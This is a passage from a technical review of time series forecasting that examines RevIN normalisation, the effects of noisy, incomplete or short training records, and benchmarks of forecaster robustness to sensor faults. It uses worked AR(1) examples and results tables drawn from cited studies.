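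Standardising each variable beforehand, as is usual, removes most such differences in size. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, tested four forecasters with and without RevIN in a common benchmark set-up. On Electricity, RevIN barely changed the MSE of three of them, which ranged from 0.168 to 0.173 without it and from 0.164 to 0.173 with it. Only Informer, an older transformer, improved much. On ETTh2, which they count among the datasets with strong shifts, RevIN reduced the MSE of all four, for example from 0.863 to 0.421 for iTransformer. These results are better evidence on drift than the 25-fold reduction, because the variables are the same in training and test.

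On Traffic, RevIN raised PatchTST's error by 12% in the shorter setting and by 18% in the longer one. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that rescaling pushed the training and test windows further apart, since the energy distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions, rose from 0.32 to 0.92. But this distance depends on the units. Global rescaling, which only changes the units, raised it to 1.39, and compared with that figure RevIN narrowed the gap. Lost information is a likelier cause of the higher error. Traffic's levels vary little between periods and sensors, so a window's level can help to predict what follows, and RevIN removes it from the network's input. However, Li and colleagues found that RevIN clearly improved two of their four forecasters on Traffic and slightly worsened the other two.

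RevIN's learned parameters α and β made no notable difference. Li and colleagues compared RevIN with and without them on four datasets, and the average MSE differed by at most 0.004. The error was lower without them on ETTh1 and Exchange, a set of exchange rates.

The last column of the table concerns training. RevIN as Kim and colleagues proposed it reverses the rescaling before computing the loss. Berthelier and colleagues obtained better forecasts by comparing the network's output with equally rescaled true values, and guessed that this gives small and large series equal weight. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, proved that it does. An error in original units is $\sigma_x$ times the rescaled error, so

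$$\text{squared loss in original units}=\sigma_x^2\times\text{squared loss on rescaled values}.$$

The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is multiplied by the same factor. If two customers have standard deviations of 1 and 10 kWh and the same rescaled error, the second has 100 times the influence on training. The imbalance also arises within a single series, because drift towards higher variance gives later windows more weight.

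Stepka and colleagues then pretrained four types of forecaster, computing the loss either on rescaled values or after reversing the rescaling. Using rescaled values lowered the MASE in all 24 comparisons, by 18.8% on average on GIFT-Eval. But 14 of the 21 published pretrained forecasters that they could classify reverse the rescaling before computing the loss. Two papers that both report using "RevIN" may therefore have trained their models on quite different objectives.

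Pretrained forecasters depend on rescaling even more, because their series range from fractions to millions. Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, retrained small versions of four such models, each time holding out one of three datasets for testing. The average MASE was 9.38 without any rescaling, 1.02 with RevIN, and 1.06 when each training dataset was standardised as a whole. But an unseen dataset has no training statistics, so at test time the models trained on standardised datasets also used each window's own mean and standard deviation. The experiment therefore shows that window statistics handle differences between series, which is the spatial shift of the previous section, but it provides little evidence about drift.

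### Outliers and the dispute over Electricity

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, obtained a very different result on Electricity. They trained DLinear with a window of 336 values, first without instance normalisation, then with RevIN, and then with a version that replaces the mean by the median and the standard deviation by a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. The table gives the MSE, with the MAE in brackets:

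| Horizon | No instance normalisation | RevIN | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 13.3 (0.396) | 104.0 (0.785) | 12.9 (0.391) |
| 192 | 15.7 (0.428) | 92.1 (0.786) | 15.2 (0.431) |
| 336 | 22.3 (0.489) | 56.6 (0.706) | 18.0 (0.446) |
| 720 | 25.0 (0.458) | 36.8 (0.616) | 24.9 (0.458) |

Fu and Yang blame outliers. Suppose 99 values in a window lie around 50 with a standard deviation of 2, and one reading is 1,050, perhaps from a sensor fault. The mean becomes 60 and the standard deviation about 100. After rescaling, the ordinary values sit close to −0.1 and differ only by hundredths, so their pattern almost disappears. Any error of 0.1 in a network's output grows to 10 units when RevIN reverses the rescaling. The median, by contrast, stays at 50. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is about 1.35. Fu and Yang multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which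 gives 2, the standard deviation of the ordinary values.

The mechanism is sound, but the size of the effect depends on unusual data. Even without RevIN, DLinear's MSE of 13.3 is nearly 80 times the roughly 0.17 that Li and colleagues report for most forecasters with the same window length. Its MAE is only about 1.5 times theirs, so a small number of very large errors must account for most of the MSE.

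Those misses probably come from gaps in the records. Berthelier and colleagues found missing values stored as zeros, which produce windows with no variation. Dividing by a standard deviation of zero makes the rescaled values extremely large, and no forecaster can predict when real readings will resume. Berthelier's team removed these windows and dropped customers with too many gaps. Fu and Yang cite the original records for 2011–2014, a longer span than the three years in the usual benchmark version. They describe no cleaning.

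Fu and Yang report that on Electricity, the standard deviation of a window is on average 500 million times its MAD. They take this as a sign of extreme outliers, but a single outlier would have to be billions of times larger than the ordinary variation to produce that ratio. Repeated values could also produce a huge ratio, because the MAD in the denominator is zero when more than half the values in a window are identical. They also report the skewness of Electricity as undefined, which happens when all the values in a window are the same.

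The eightfold rise in error is not stable either. Fu and Yang also tested an adaptive method that selects RevIN on Electricity. At 96 steps, its MSE was 127.7 in one table and 195.0 in another, while RevIN itself had an MSE of 104.0. On a random subset of the test data, the median version scored only slightly lower than RevIN, at 53.9 against 56.7.

The closest match in the other study is DLinear on known customers with long windows, where RevIN changed the error by a few per cent on the cleaned data. The conflict between the two papers is therefore smaller than it looks from their headline figures. RevIN appears safe on the cleaned Electricity data but can fail badly on records with long gaps. Cleaning is the most likely explanation for the difference, but this is unproven because neither paper ran the same code on both versions of the data.

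Median-based statistics also have a drawback. Fu and Yang point out that a spike may be the first sign of a more volatile regime, and that a method that ignores it will respond late. On ETTh2 at 192 steps, the median version was slightly worse than RevIN (0.162 against 0.153). On Exchange at 720 steps, both methods had more than twice the error of DLinear without instance normalisation (0.797 and 0.842 against 0.346).

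### Later remedies

Several methods keep RevIN's outline and change one part of it:

- Non-stationary Transformers give the window's mean and standard deviation back to the network, inside the layers where a transformer computes its weights. The network can then tell a window near the meter's limit from one far below it. The method works only for transformers.
- Dish-TS learns to compute one level and scale for the input and a different pair for the output, so the forecast no longer has to return to the window's own level.
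- SAN divides the window into slices, rescales each one separately and forecasts the mean and standard deviation of the slices to come.
- NoRIN replaces the linear rescaling with a curved one.

Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, start from the fact that shifting and stretching a set of values leaves its skewness and the weight of its tails unchanged. Their method uses

$$z=\varepsilon+\delta\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{x-\text{median}}{\text{MAD}}\right),$$

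which is nearly linear for small deviations and logarithmic for large ones. In the window with one faulty reading, with δ = 1 and ε = 0, an ordinary value of 52 becomes 1.2 and the reading of 1,050 becomes 7.3, so the pattern of the ordinary values survives. When the authors trained δ and ε together with the network, the curve flattened back into a straight line within a few epochs. They therefore chose both by a separate search on the validation data.

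NoRIN had a lower MSE than RevIN in 83 of 90 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon. The gain was large for PatchTST on Exchange at 720 steps (1.147 to 0.942) and tiny on ETTm1 at 96 steps (0.2985 to 0.2967). Each combination had 60 search trials, so part of the gain may come from extra tuning. The datasets did not include Electricity. NoRIN is still affine-equivariant, because the median and MAD follow shifts and rescaling of the window just as the mean and standard deviation do. It can reduce the damage from outliers but cannot detect a saturated meter.

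Methods that learn to predict the output's level and scale, such as Dish-TS and SAN, have not proved reliably better than RevIN, which copies them from the input window. On ETTh2, Li and colleagues found Dish-TS worse than RevIN with all four forecasters, and SAN better than RevIN with only one. Zhang and Xiao tested PatchTST on Exchange at 336 steps with three seeds. With Dish-TS, the mean MSE was 6.07 and the standard deviation 8.30; with RevIN, the MSE was 0.37 and varied little across seeds. Dish-TS and SAN learn from the training period how the future level depends on the past level, and drift can change that relation too.

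APT, the method Li and colleagues propose, sets α and β from the time of day and the day of the week. Adding it to RevIN lowered iTransformer's MSE on ETTh2 from 0.421 to 0.393. These calendar inputs suit regimes that recur on schedule, such as weekends, but cannot indicate an unscheduled change such as a lockdown.

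## What do short, noisy or incomplete training records do to a forecaster?

Rescaling adjusts the context window when the forecaster is in use, but the forecaster's parameters are learned from the training record. If that record is short, noisy or full of gaps, the parameters can encode a relation that never existed in the series.

### Measurement noise

Take again the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, whose values have a variance of 11.1 around their mean. Suppose that a cheap sensor adds independent noise to every reading, also with a variance of 11.1. Least squares estimates the coefficient by dividing the covariance of successive readings by the variance of the readings. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged but doubles the variance:

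$$\hat\phi=\frac{0.8\times 11.1}{11.1+11.1}=0.4.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. In general, the fitted coefficient is the true one multiplied by the attenuation factor, which *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives as

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

A longer record doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong coefficient, 0.4. A constant offset in every reading does less harm. According to *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020), it changes the fitted constant but not the coefficient.

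As long as the sensor stays the same, 0.4 is the right coefficient for a forecast from the last reading alone. A reading 10 above the mean reflects a true deviation of only 5 on average, and 80% of that is 4. The trouble starts when data quality differs between training and use. The table gives the one-step MSE against the true next value:

| | Used on clean readings | Used on noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
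| Fitted to clean readings (0.8) | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Fitted to noisy readings (0.4) | 5.8 | 7.6 |

The mean squared errors in the two mismatched cases are $4+(0.8-0.4)^2\times 11.1\approx 5.8$ and $4+0.8^2\times 11.1\approx 11.1$. The second equals the variance of the series, so a model with perfectly estimated parameters does no better on the noisy sensor than always forecasting the mean.

A change in data quality therefore acts like a conditional shift, even though the process itself has not changed. It can also go unnoticed. When an operator replaces the noisy sensor with a good one, the MSE falls from 7.6 to 5.8, so the forecaster seems to have improved, but its MSE is still 44% higher than a refitted model's. Instance normalisation can't correct the coefficient.

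A longer context window reduces the damage by averaging out some of the noise. The best forecast from the whole noisy history puts a weight of 0.3 on the latest deviation and halves the weight for each older one. Its MSE is 6.7 on noisy readings and 5.3 on clean ones. Another remedy is to model the noise explicitly. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, simulated noisy series and found that an autoregression with a separate noise term recovered the true parameters better overall than an ARMA model, which handles the noise only indirectly. For the short records usual in psychology, they recommend Bayesian estimation.

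When a model has several inputs, noise in one usually distorts the weights of the others too. If the temperature readings used in a load forecast are noisy, the model will shift weight to whatever correlates with temperature, such as the time of year. Small amounts of noise do little harm. In the simulations of *Modeling within-level latent interaction effects in multilevel vector-autoregressive models*, when 90% of the measured variance was signal, bias stayed below 10% for all parameters except an interaction effect.

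### Outliers

Training targets with large, one-sided errors shift the forecasts. Suppose the true value after a given context averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2, but in 10% of cases a fault adds 30. A model that minimises squared error forecasts the mean of the recorded values, which is 53. One that minimises absolute error forecasts their median, 50.3. If the fault affects 30% of cases, the forecasts rise to 59 and 51.1.

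Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, turned this into a theorem. Let a share η of the targets have a faulty value $y^A$ in place of the true value y. If the loss ℓ satisfies $\ell(f,y)+\ell(f,y^A)=C$, where C does not depend on the forecast f, then the expected loss on the faulty data is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(f,y)+\eta\,\ell(f,y^A)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell(f,y)+\eta C.$$

When η is below one half, the same forecast minimises both this loss and the loss on clean data. The absolute error meets the condition only while f lies between y and $y^A$, which explains why the median above is slightly off. The squared error never meets it. If the faults are random noise with mean zero, both the absolute and squared errors lead to the right forecast, given enough data.

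To test this, Cheng and colleagues corrupted the training data in Electricity and Traffic and trained a small recurrent network to forecast the next value from the previous 16. The table gives the MAE on clean test data when 30% of the training values are faulty. Their method, RobustTSF, estimates a smooth trend, drops training windows whose latest values lie far from it, and trains on the rest with absolute loss.

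| Dataset and method | No added faults | Constant added | Value replaced by a constant | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, squared loss | 0.187 | 0.239 | 0.305 | 0.227 |
| Electricity, absolute loss | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Electricity, RobustTSF | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.177 |
| Traffic, squared loss | 0.196 | 0.233 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
| Traffic, absolute loss | 0.194 | 0.231 | 0.295 | 0.233 |
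| Traffic, RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.243 | 0.202 |

These results fit the theorem poorly. Under the theorem, squared loss should cope with random noise, but its error on Traffic rose by half, and the two losses did equally badly there when a constant was added. The theorem assumes clean inputs, whereas these faults also corrupted the context windows, where they cause attenuation. The results fit better with RobustTSF, which removes most windows with faulty recent values. With it, using squared instead of absolute loss on Electricity raised the MAE by 0.055 for replaced values, 0.010 for an added constant and only 0.004 for random noise.

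Faults in the most recent values do the most harm because the forecast depends most on those values. In a separate test with clean targets, Cheng and colleagues replaced 20% of the Electricity inputs with a constant. The MAE stayed at 0.182 when the faults were in the oldest part of the window and rose to 0.223 when they were in the newest part.

These figures are optimistic for every method, because they come from whichever of 30 passes through the training data had the lowest error on the clean test set. After the last pass, squared loss with replaced values had an MAE of 0.354 on Electricity, compared with 0.305 at the best pass. RobustTSF went from 0.194 to 0.204, so its lead does not depend on choosing the best pass. There seem to be no independent tests of RobustTSF. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites it but compares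 other methods, and puts the faults into the inputs of trained models rather than into the training data.

### Gaps

The effect of missing values depends on why they are missing. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026) sets out the three standard cases:

- Missing completely at random: the loss has nothing to do with any of the values, as when a sensor's connection drops out.
- Missing at random: the chance of a loss depends only on values that were recorded. A station might, for instance, fail more often on days when its own thermometer shows frost.
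- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the lost value itself, as when a sensor saturates.

Only the last case necessarily distorts the recorded relation. Suppose the AR(1) series has a mean of 50 and the meter loses every value above 53. After a reading of 52, the next value averages 51.6, but about a quarter of the time it exceeds 53 and is lost. The values that are recorded average 50.8, so a forecaster trained on them will predict too low just before the peaks. The record alone doesn't show how far above 53 the lost values were.

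Road sensors may be a real example. In *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data*, Sunesh, Ma and Nilol (2026) modeled the chance of a blackout as depending on the state of the traffic. This lowered the error of their reconstructed speeds from 4.264 to 4.177 miles per hour, and the 95% interval for the difference barely excluded zero. Modeling the dependence therefore helped little on this dataset, and it took about twice the training time.

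Most forecasters need complete windows, so practitioners fill the gaps or close them up. Both change the learned pattern, even if the values went missing for harmless reasons. If every second value of the AR(1) series is missing, a model that uses only the last value will learn one of these coefficients:

| Treatment of the gaps | Fitted coefficient (true: 0.8) | One-step MSE on complete data |
|---|---|---|
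| Insert the mean | 0 | 11.1 |
| Close up the gaps | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.82 | 4.0 |
| Interpolate linearly | 0.90 | 4.1 |

Filling the gaps with the mean destroys the relation between neighbouring values, because one of any two neighbours is then always the mean. Joining up the values on either side of each gap changes the time interval between neighbours, a problem that *ITSY* (2026) also describes for methods that search for causal links.

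Interpolation does more damage in a model with two inputs, though it looks harmless here. An interpolated value is the average of its neighbours, so it contains half of the value that follows, which is the next target. Doubling the interpolated value and subtracting the value before it gives that target exactly. The least-squares fit partly reflects this relation, with weights of 1.34 and −0.48 instead of 0.8 and 0. The model's MSE is 1.5 on the interpolated record, well below the 4 that the noise makes unavoidable, but 5.2 on complete data.

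In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed between 20% and 70% of the values at random and trained seven forecasters, once on the incomplete data and once after a neural network had filled the gaps. Filling the gaps raised the MAE of all seven on ETTh1 and Electricity. PatchTST's MAE rose from 0.324 to 0.386 on ETTh1 and from 0.036 to 0.105 on Electricity. On Metr-LA, a set of traffic speeds, filling lowered the MAE of six forecasters but raised the MSE of six, which suggests that typical errors shrank but large ones became more common.

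The test put filling at a disadvantage, because the network had learned to fill gaps with only 10% of the values missing and was then tested with up to 70% missing, which is itself a shift in data quality. The result on air-quality records, where the gaps are natural, is more convincing. All eleven methods that Yang and colleagues compared had higher errors on the observed values after filling, with DLinear's MAE rising from 0.598 to 0.653.

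Better methods of filling gaps may change this. Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, found pretrained models useful for filling gaps in 33 datasets that the models had not trained on. But they measured how accurately the models restored the missing values, and the interpolation example shows that a forecaster can still learn the wrong weights from plausible values. There is also less evidence on training with gaps than the number of papers suggests. According to *Merlin* (2025), existing work generally assumes complete training data, on the grounds that sensors tend to work properly when new.

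### Short records

A record can be short even if it has thousands of values, because neighbouring values repeat much of the same information. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (2022) measures this by a variance inflation ratio, which compares the true uncertainty of an estimate with what it would be if the values were independent. For the mean of an AR(1) series with coefficient ρ, the ratio is

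$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

or 9 when ρ = 0.8. Ninety values then determine the mean no better than ten independent ones would, and its standard error is about 1.05 instead of 0.35. A long-range forecast, which is almost entirely the estimated mean, carries that whole error.

Sliding windows make the record look even longer because the training pairs they produce overlap. ETTh1 yields 8,209 training pairs per variable, but only 20 fit side by side without sharing any values.

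Seasonal patterns depend on the number of complete cycles. Suppose a forecaster estimates the value for each point in the cycle by averaging n past cycles, with independent noise of variance s² from one cycle to the next. Its MSE is

$$s^2\left(1+\frac1n\right).$$

With ten cycles the error is 10% above the minimum, with two it is 50% above, and with one it is double the minimum. ETTh1's training set covers about 51 weeks, which is plenty for learning a weekly pattern but amounts to only about one annual cycle. With a single year of data, no method can distinguish a seasonal rise between January and June from a trend.

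Scarce data also lead to overfitting, in which the parameters follow the noise in the training pairs. The workshop's linear rule, with as many unknowns as training pairs, would have reached a training error of zero on almost any eight numbers. For a linear model with p weights, n independent training pairs, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance σ², the expected errors are

$$\text{training: }\sigma^2\left(1-\frac pn\right),\qquad \text{new data: }\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

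With σ² = 4 and ten weights, training on 30 pairs gives an MSE of 2.7 on the training data and 6.1 on new data. Training on 300 pairs gives 3.9 and 4.1.

Neural networks have far more parameters than this, and practitioners limit overfitting mainly by stopping training early. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the Electricity model trained with squared loss had an MAE of 0.187 at its best and 0.205 after the last pass, even without added faults. Choosing when to stop normally requires validation data, which leaves even less of the record for training. Cheng and colleagues did not use validation data because, if the record is faulty, the validation data are too.

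### Irregular observations on a regular grid

Many scientific and medical records have no fixed interval. To use them with an ordinary forecaster, a researcher chooses an interval, moves each observation to the nearest grid point and marks the empty points as missing. In an example from *Closing the Loop* (2026), observations at times 1, 4 and 6 become a grid of six points with gaps at 2, 3 and 5. Moving an observation by up to half an hour can cause an error of up to 13% of a daily cycle's amplitude where the cycle is steepest. The researcher then has to fill the gaps.

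Ignoring the times is worse. In the AR(1) series, the value at time 4 keeps 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of the deviation at time 1, and the value at time 6 keeps 0.64 of the deviation at time 4. A model that treats the three readings as successive hours learns a coefficient between these two instead of the true hourly value of 0.8. *StarEmbed* (2025) found that pretrained forecasters treat measurements of variable stars as if they were evenly spaced, which distorts the stars' periods. The models still performed competitively on the astronomical tasks.

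*Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, a paper by ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues from a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the loss of accuracy from such preprocessing is large, depends on the architecture and is "invisible under conventional benchmarks". Those benchmarks miss it because their data are already on a grid. If the test targets include interpolated values, the distortion can even improve the score. The two-input model above, for example, would appear to have an MSE of 1.5. ODonnell and colleagues propose a benchmark of data from nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate research that keeps the original timestamps.

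In a milder case, each variable is recorded at its own regular interval. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, combined solar power at 20-minute intervals with wind power at 5-minute intervals. Their model reads each variable at its own rate and had an MSE of 0.403, counting only real observations. TimeXer, a transformer that needs interpolated inputs, had an MSE of 0.424, or 5% more, although the two models are almost equally accurate on regular data from ETTm1. Jang and colleagues attribute such gaps to interpolation, which weakens fast cycles. But TimeFilter also received interpolated inputs and had an MSE of 0.404, so the architecture matters at least as much here.

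Pretrained forecasters seem to fall further behind specialised methods when most values are missing. *BITS* (2026) tested three of them on irregular data without further training, and they generally did worse than specialised methods. The gap was largest on PhysioNet and USHCN, two very sparse datasets. One of the three, MIRA, remained competitive on ClusterTrace, which has the most irregular timing but few missing values. Missing values may therefore be a greater obstacle than uneven spacing, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

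## What happens when the recent history given to a trained forecaster is faulty?

A forecaster trained on a long, clean record can still fail in use because it forecasts from recent readings, and a sensor can freeze, lose its calibration or drop out. Two 2026 benchmarks measure the damage by adding artificial faults to the context windows of trained models. Their results differ on which forecasters are fragile, partly because the faults differ greatly in size and partly because one benchmark includes changes that are not sensor faults.

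### Clean and corrupted pairs

To isolate the effect of a fault, a tester runs the same model on the recorded context and on a copy with the fault added, then compares both forecasts with the same recorded future. The model, season and target are the same in both runs, so only the fault can explain any difference in error. The French lockdown figures could not be used to isolate an effect in this way.

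The design assumes that the fault leaves the future unchanged, which is true of a sensor fault because a thermometer that reads too high doesn't change the room's temperature. The assumption fails when the process itself changes, although the context window may look exactly the same in both cases.

Take the AR(1) series with mean 50, coefficient 0.8 and a standard deviation of 3.33. Suppose that every reading in the window is 2.5 higher than it would otherwise have been, either because the sensor is off or because the level really has risen. The table gives the MSE for a forecaster with a fixed mean of 50 and for one that uses the mean of the last 96 values:

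| Forecaster and horizon | No change | Sensor reads 2.5 too high | Level really rises by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean, 1 step | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Fixed mean, 24 steps | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.3 |
| Window mean, 1 step | 4.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Window mean, 24 steps | 12.1 | 18.4 | 12.1 |

At 24 steps, the sensor fault does not increase the fixed mean's error, and the real change does not increase the window mean's. No forecaster that sees only this series can have both advantages, because the windows in the last two columns are identical. Other sensors may help distinguish the two cases, for instance if a neighbouring one shows no rise. A tester who injects such an offset therefore has to decide whether it represents a fault or a real change, and the choice of target determines which forecaster looks robust.

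### Eight sensor faults

Windmann and colleagues restrict their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, to faults in the measurements. They exclude changes in the process because scoring those would require the future that would have followed, which only a simulator could supply. Their eight faults cover wrong values, wrong timing and lost readings:

| Fault | Effect on the context window | Strongest setting |
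|---|---|---|
| Offset | Adds a constant to the whole window | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks all values towards the training mean | A quarter of the true deviation |
| Noise | Adds independent random errors | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Raises a single reading | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Plays half the window too slowly | Factor of 5 |
| Time compression | Plays half the window too fast and may then repeat the last value | Factor of 10 |
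| Stuck sensor | Freezes readings at one value | All but the first reading |
| Missing data | Removes the same stretch from all variables and repeats the last value | Half the window |

Each variable's standard deviation comes from the training data. Windmann and colleagues use "drift" here to mean the constant offset, not a change in the series.

Each test window gets a severity drawn between 0 and 1, with 1 the strongest. A severity of 0.4, for example, gives an offset of 0.3 standard deviations. Higher severity also affects more variables, up to half of them, except that missing data always affects all of them. Some of the limits were guided by published fault records. One aerospace source lists constant errors of 1.2–60% of the nominal value and gain errors that multiply readings by 0.3 to 0.7. But the limits are common test settings, not estimates of how large or frequent faults are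 in any particular plant.

For a model f and a fault p, degradation is the ratio of the two errors, and worst-scenario degradation is the largest ratio over the eight faults:

$$D_p(f)=\frac{\text{MSE}_p(f)}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}(f)},\qquad D_w(f)=\max_p D_p(f).$$

A $D_w$ of 1.3 means that the most damaging type of fault raises the MSE by 30%. Because $\text{MSE}_p$ is averaged over 10,000 sampled windows and all severities, $D_w$ describes the worst type of fault at typical severity, and the error on a single window can be far higher. Multiplying $D_w$ by the clean MSE gives the MSE under that fault.

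The four tasks all use a context window of 96 hours. For Beijing air quality and the Penmanshiel wind turbine, the models forecast a single variable (fine particles and power output) 6 hours ahead. For ETTh1 and Traffic they forecast all variables 96 hours ahead. Besides forecasters already described, the comparison includes GRU, a recurrent network, ModernTCN, a convolutional one, and TSMixer, which consists of simple fully connected layers. Each cell shows the clean MSE followed by the worst-scenario degradation:

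| Forecaster | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive or seasonal naive | 0.353, 1.35 | 0.389, 1.32 | 0.634, 1.29 | 1.270, 1.21 |
| DLinear | 0.329, 1.63 | 0.340, 1.26 | 0.438, 1.25 | 0.684, 1.18 |
| GRU | 0.281, 1.25 | 0.346, 1.06 | 0.664, 1.06 | 0.726, 1.28 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301, 1.50 | 0.336, 1.18 | 0.462, 1.22 | 0.575, 1.27 |
| TSMixer | 0.359, 1.15 | 0.353, 1.26 | 0.475, 1.17 | 0.631, 1.29 |
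| PatchTST | 0.338, 1.38 | 0.354, 1.20 | 0.431, 1.31 | 0.453, 1.68 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 0.349, 1.23 | 0.401, 1.16 | 0.496, 1.45 | 0.602, 1.91 |

The rule in the top row repeats the last value on the first two datasets and the last day's values on the other two, because those choices did better on validation data.

Low degradation alone is not a good reason to choose a model. GRU degrades least on ETTh1, but it is less accurate than the seasonal naive rule even without faults. On Traffic, PatchTST degrades more than the seasonal naive rule, but its error under the worst fault is still about half that of the rule (0.759 against 1.537).

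### Why Chronos-2 degrades on two datasets

Chronos-2 degrades most on ETTh1 and Traffic. It degrades little on the other two datasets, but its clean error there is close to that of repeating the last value, slightly lower on Beijing air and slightly higher on the turbine. It has only 96 hours of context to learn from for each series, whereas the trained models have also learned from the training data.

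Frozen readings from stuck sensors cause most of the damage on ETTh1 and Traffic. On Traffic, this fault raised the error of Chronos-2 by 91%, compared with 32% for the worst timing fault and 12% for the worst value fault. Windmann and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, the explanation that a zero-shot model has to infer from the window whether a flat stretch is a failure or normal behaviour, while a model trained on the dataset has already learned from these sensors' usual behaviour.

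Two of the study's own checks weaken the case that Chronos-2 is unusually fragile. The first drew mild faults more often than severe ones. Chronos-2 still came last, but narrowly, with 1.382 against PatchTST's 1.378 on Traffic and 1.209 against the seasonal naive rule's 1.200 on ETTh1. The second kept the ETTh1 inputs and fault rules but scored only the oil temperature forecasts. Chronos-2 then had the second-lowest degradation of the seven forecasters at both 96 hours (1.69) and 6 hours (5.97).

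All the ratios in the 6-hour oil temperature test are high, from 5.6 for GRU to 7.5 for the naive rule. Oil temperature changes slowly, so the clean MSE is only about 0.02, and noise of up to one standard deviation adds much more error than that. The ratio therefore depends as much on how predictable the target is as on the model, so comparing ratios across datasets is not very informative.

The benchmark also fills gaps with the last value without marking them, although a real system might have a record of which values are missing, and many pretrained forecasters can accept marked gaps. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a pretrained forecaster of that name, reports a paired test in which three pretrained models received contexts with 10% to 75% of the values marked as missing. TiRex's CRPS rose by 11% when 10% of the values were missing and by 50% when 75% were. Scattered gaps did more harm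 than continuous ones at every rate. The paper's explanation is that scattered gaps affect every patch, while a continuous gap leaves most patches complete. Marking gaps therefore doesn't make them harmless. Nobody has yet tested the same gaps with and without marking, which would show how much of Chronos-2's loss of accuracy comes from the filling.

### Fragility that validation does not reveal

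Windmann and colleagues trained each model three times from different random seeds. On Beijing air, PatchTST's worst-scenario degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 across the three runs, while its MSE on clean data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338.

They then examined 14 settings of PatchTST whose clean validation losses were within 3% of the best. A single spike hurt the four settings that combined a wide network with a high learning rate most, and their average degradation was 2.39. The other ten were most sensitive to noise and averaged 1.33. Selecting by validation loss would choose between the two groups more or less by chance, and at one of the three seeds it did choose one of the four fragile settings. For most other models, the results varied little between seeds.

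### Remedies, and the cost of RevIN

The benchmark also compares seven ways of making a forecaster more robust:

- Adversarial training alters the training inputs, within small limits, in the direction that raises the loss most.
- Randomised training adds random noise to the training inputs.
- Fault augmentation trains on artificial faults. Windmann and colleagues used types that differ from the eight in the test, such as growing offsets and short bursts of lost data.
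- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models.
- Randomised smoothing combines one model's forecasts for several noisy copies of the input.
- Adaptive robust loss reduces the influence of large errors during training.
- RevIN is the window rescaling described earlier.

The table gives the average change in worst-scenario degradation in the main run, so negative values are improvements:

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
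|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomised training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | +0.001 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

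Training on altered inputs helps on the two datasets where noise causes most of the damage, but hardly helps on Traffic, where lost readings cause most of it. Fault augmentation lowers degradation on all four datasets in this run, but on Beijing air and the turbine it lowered degradation with some random seeds and raised it with others. Ensembles do little to reduce degradation, though in the main run they were the only method that lowered both the clean error and the error under the worst fault on every dataset.

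RevIN raised the average degradation on every dataset and at every seed. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because degradation is measured relative to clean MSE, which RevIN lowered by 0.045 on ETTh1 and 0.063 on Traffic. But the average error under the worst fault also rose, by 0.010 on ETTh1 and 0.071 on Traffic. This could happen because, as the AR(1) table shows, RevIN makes the forecast at every horizon move with any offset in the window, even when the offset comes from a faulty sensor rather than a real change in level. A stuck sensor also distorts the window's standard deviation. Consistent with this, RevIN raised average degradation under offsets and stuck sensors on all four datasets, although Windmann and colleagues note that their comparison does not isolate the mechanism.

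Some results on ETTh1 were exceptions to the averages. RevIN reduced GRU's clean error so much that even the error under the worst fault fell by 0.040. When mild faults were more common, RevIN also lowered the average error under the worst fault by 0.029. RevIN may well remain the better choice for a series whose level drifts often and whose sensors rarely fail badly.

### TS-Fault and its four modes

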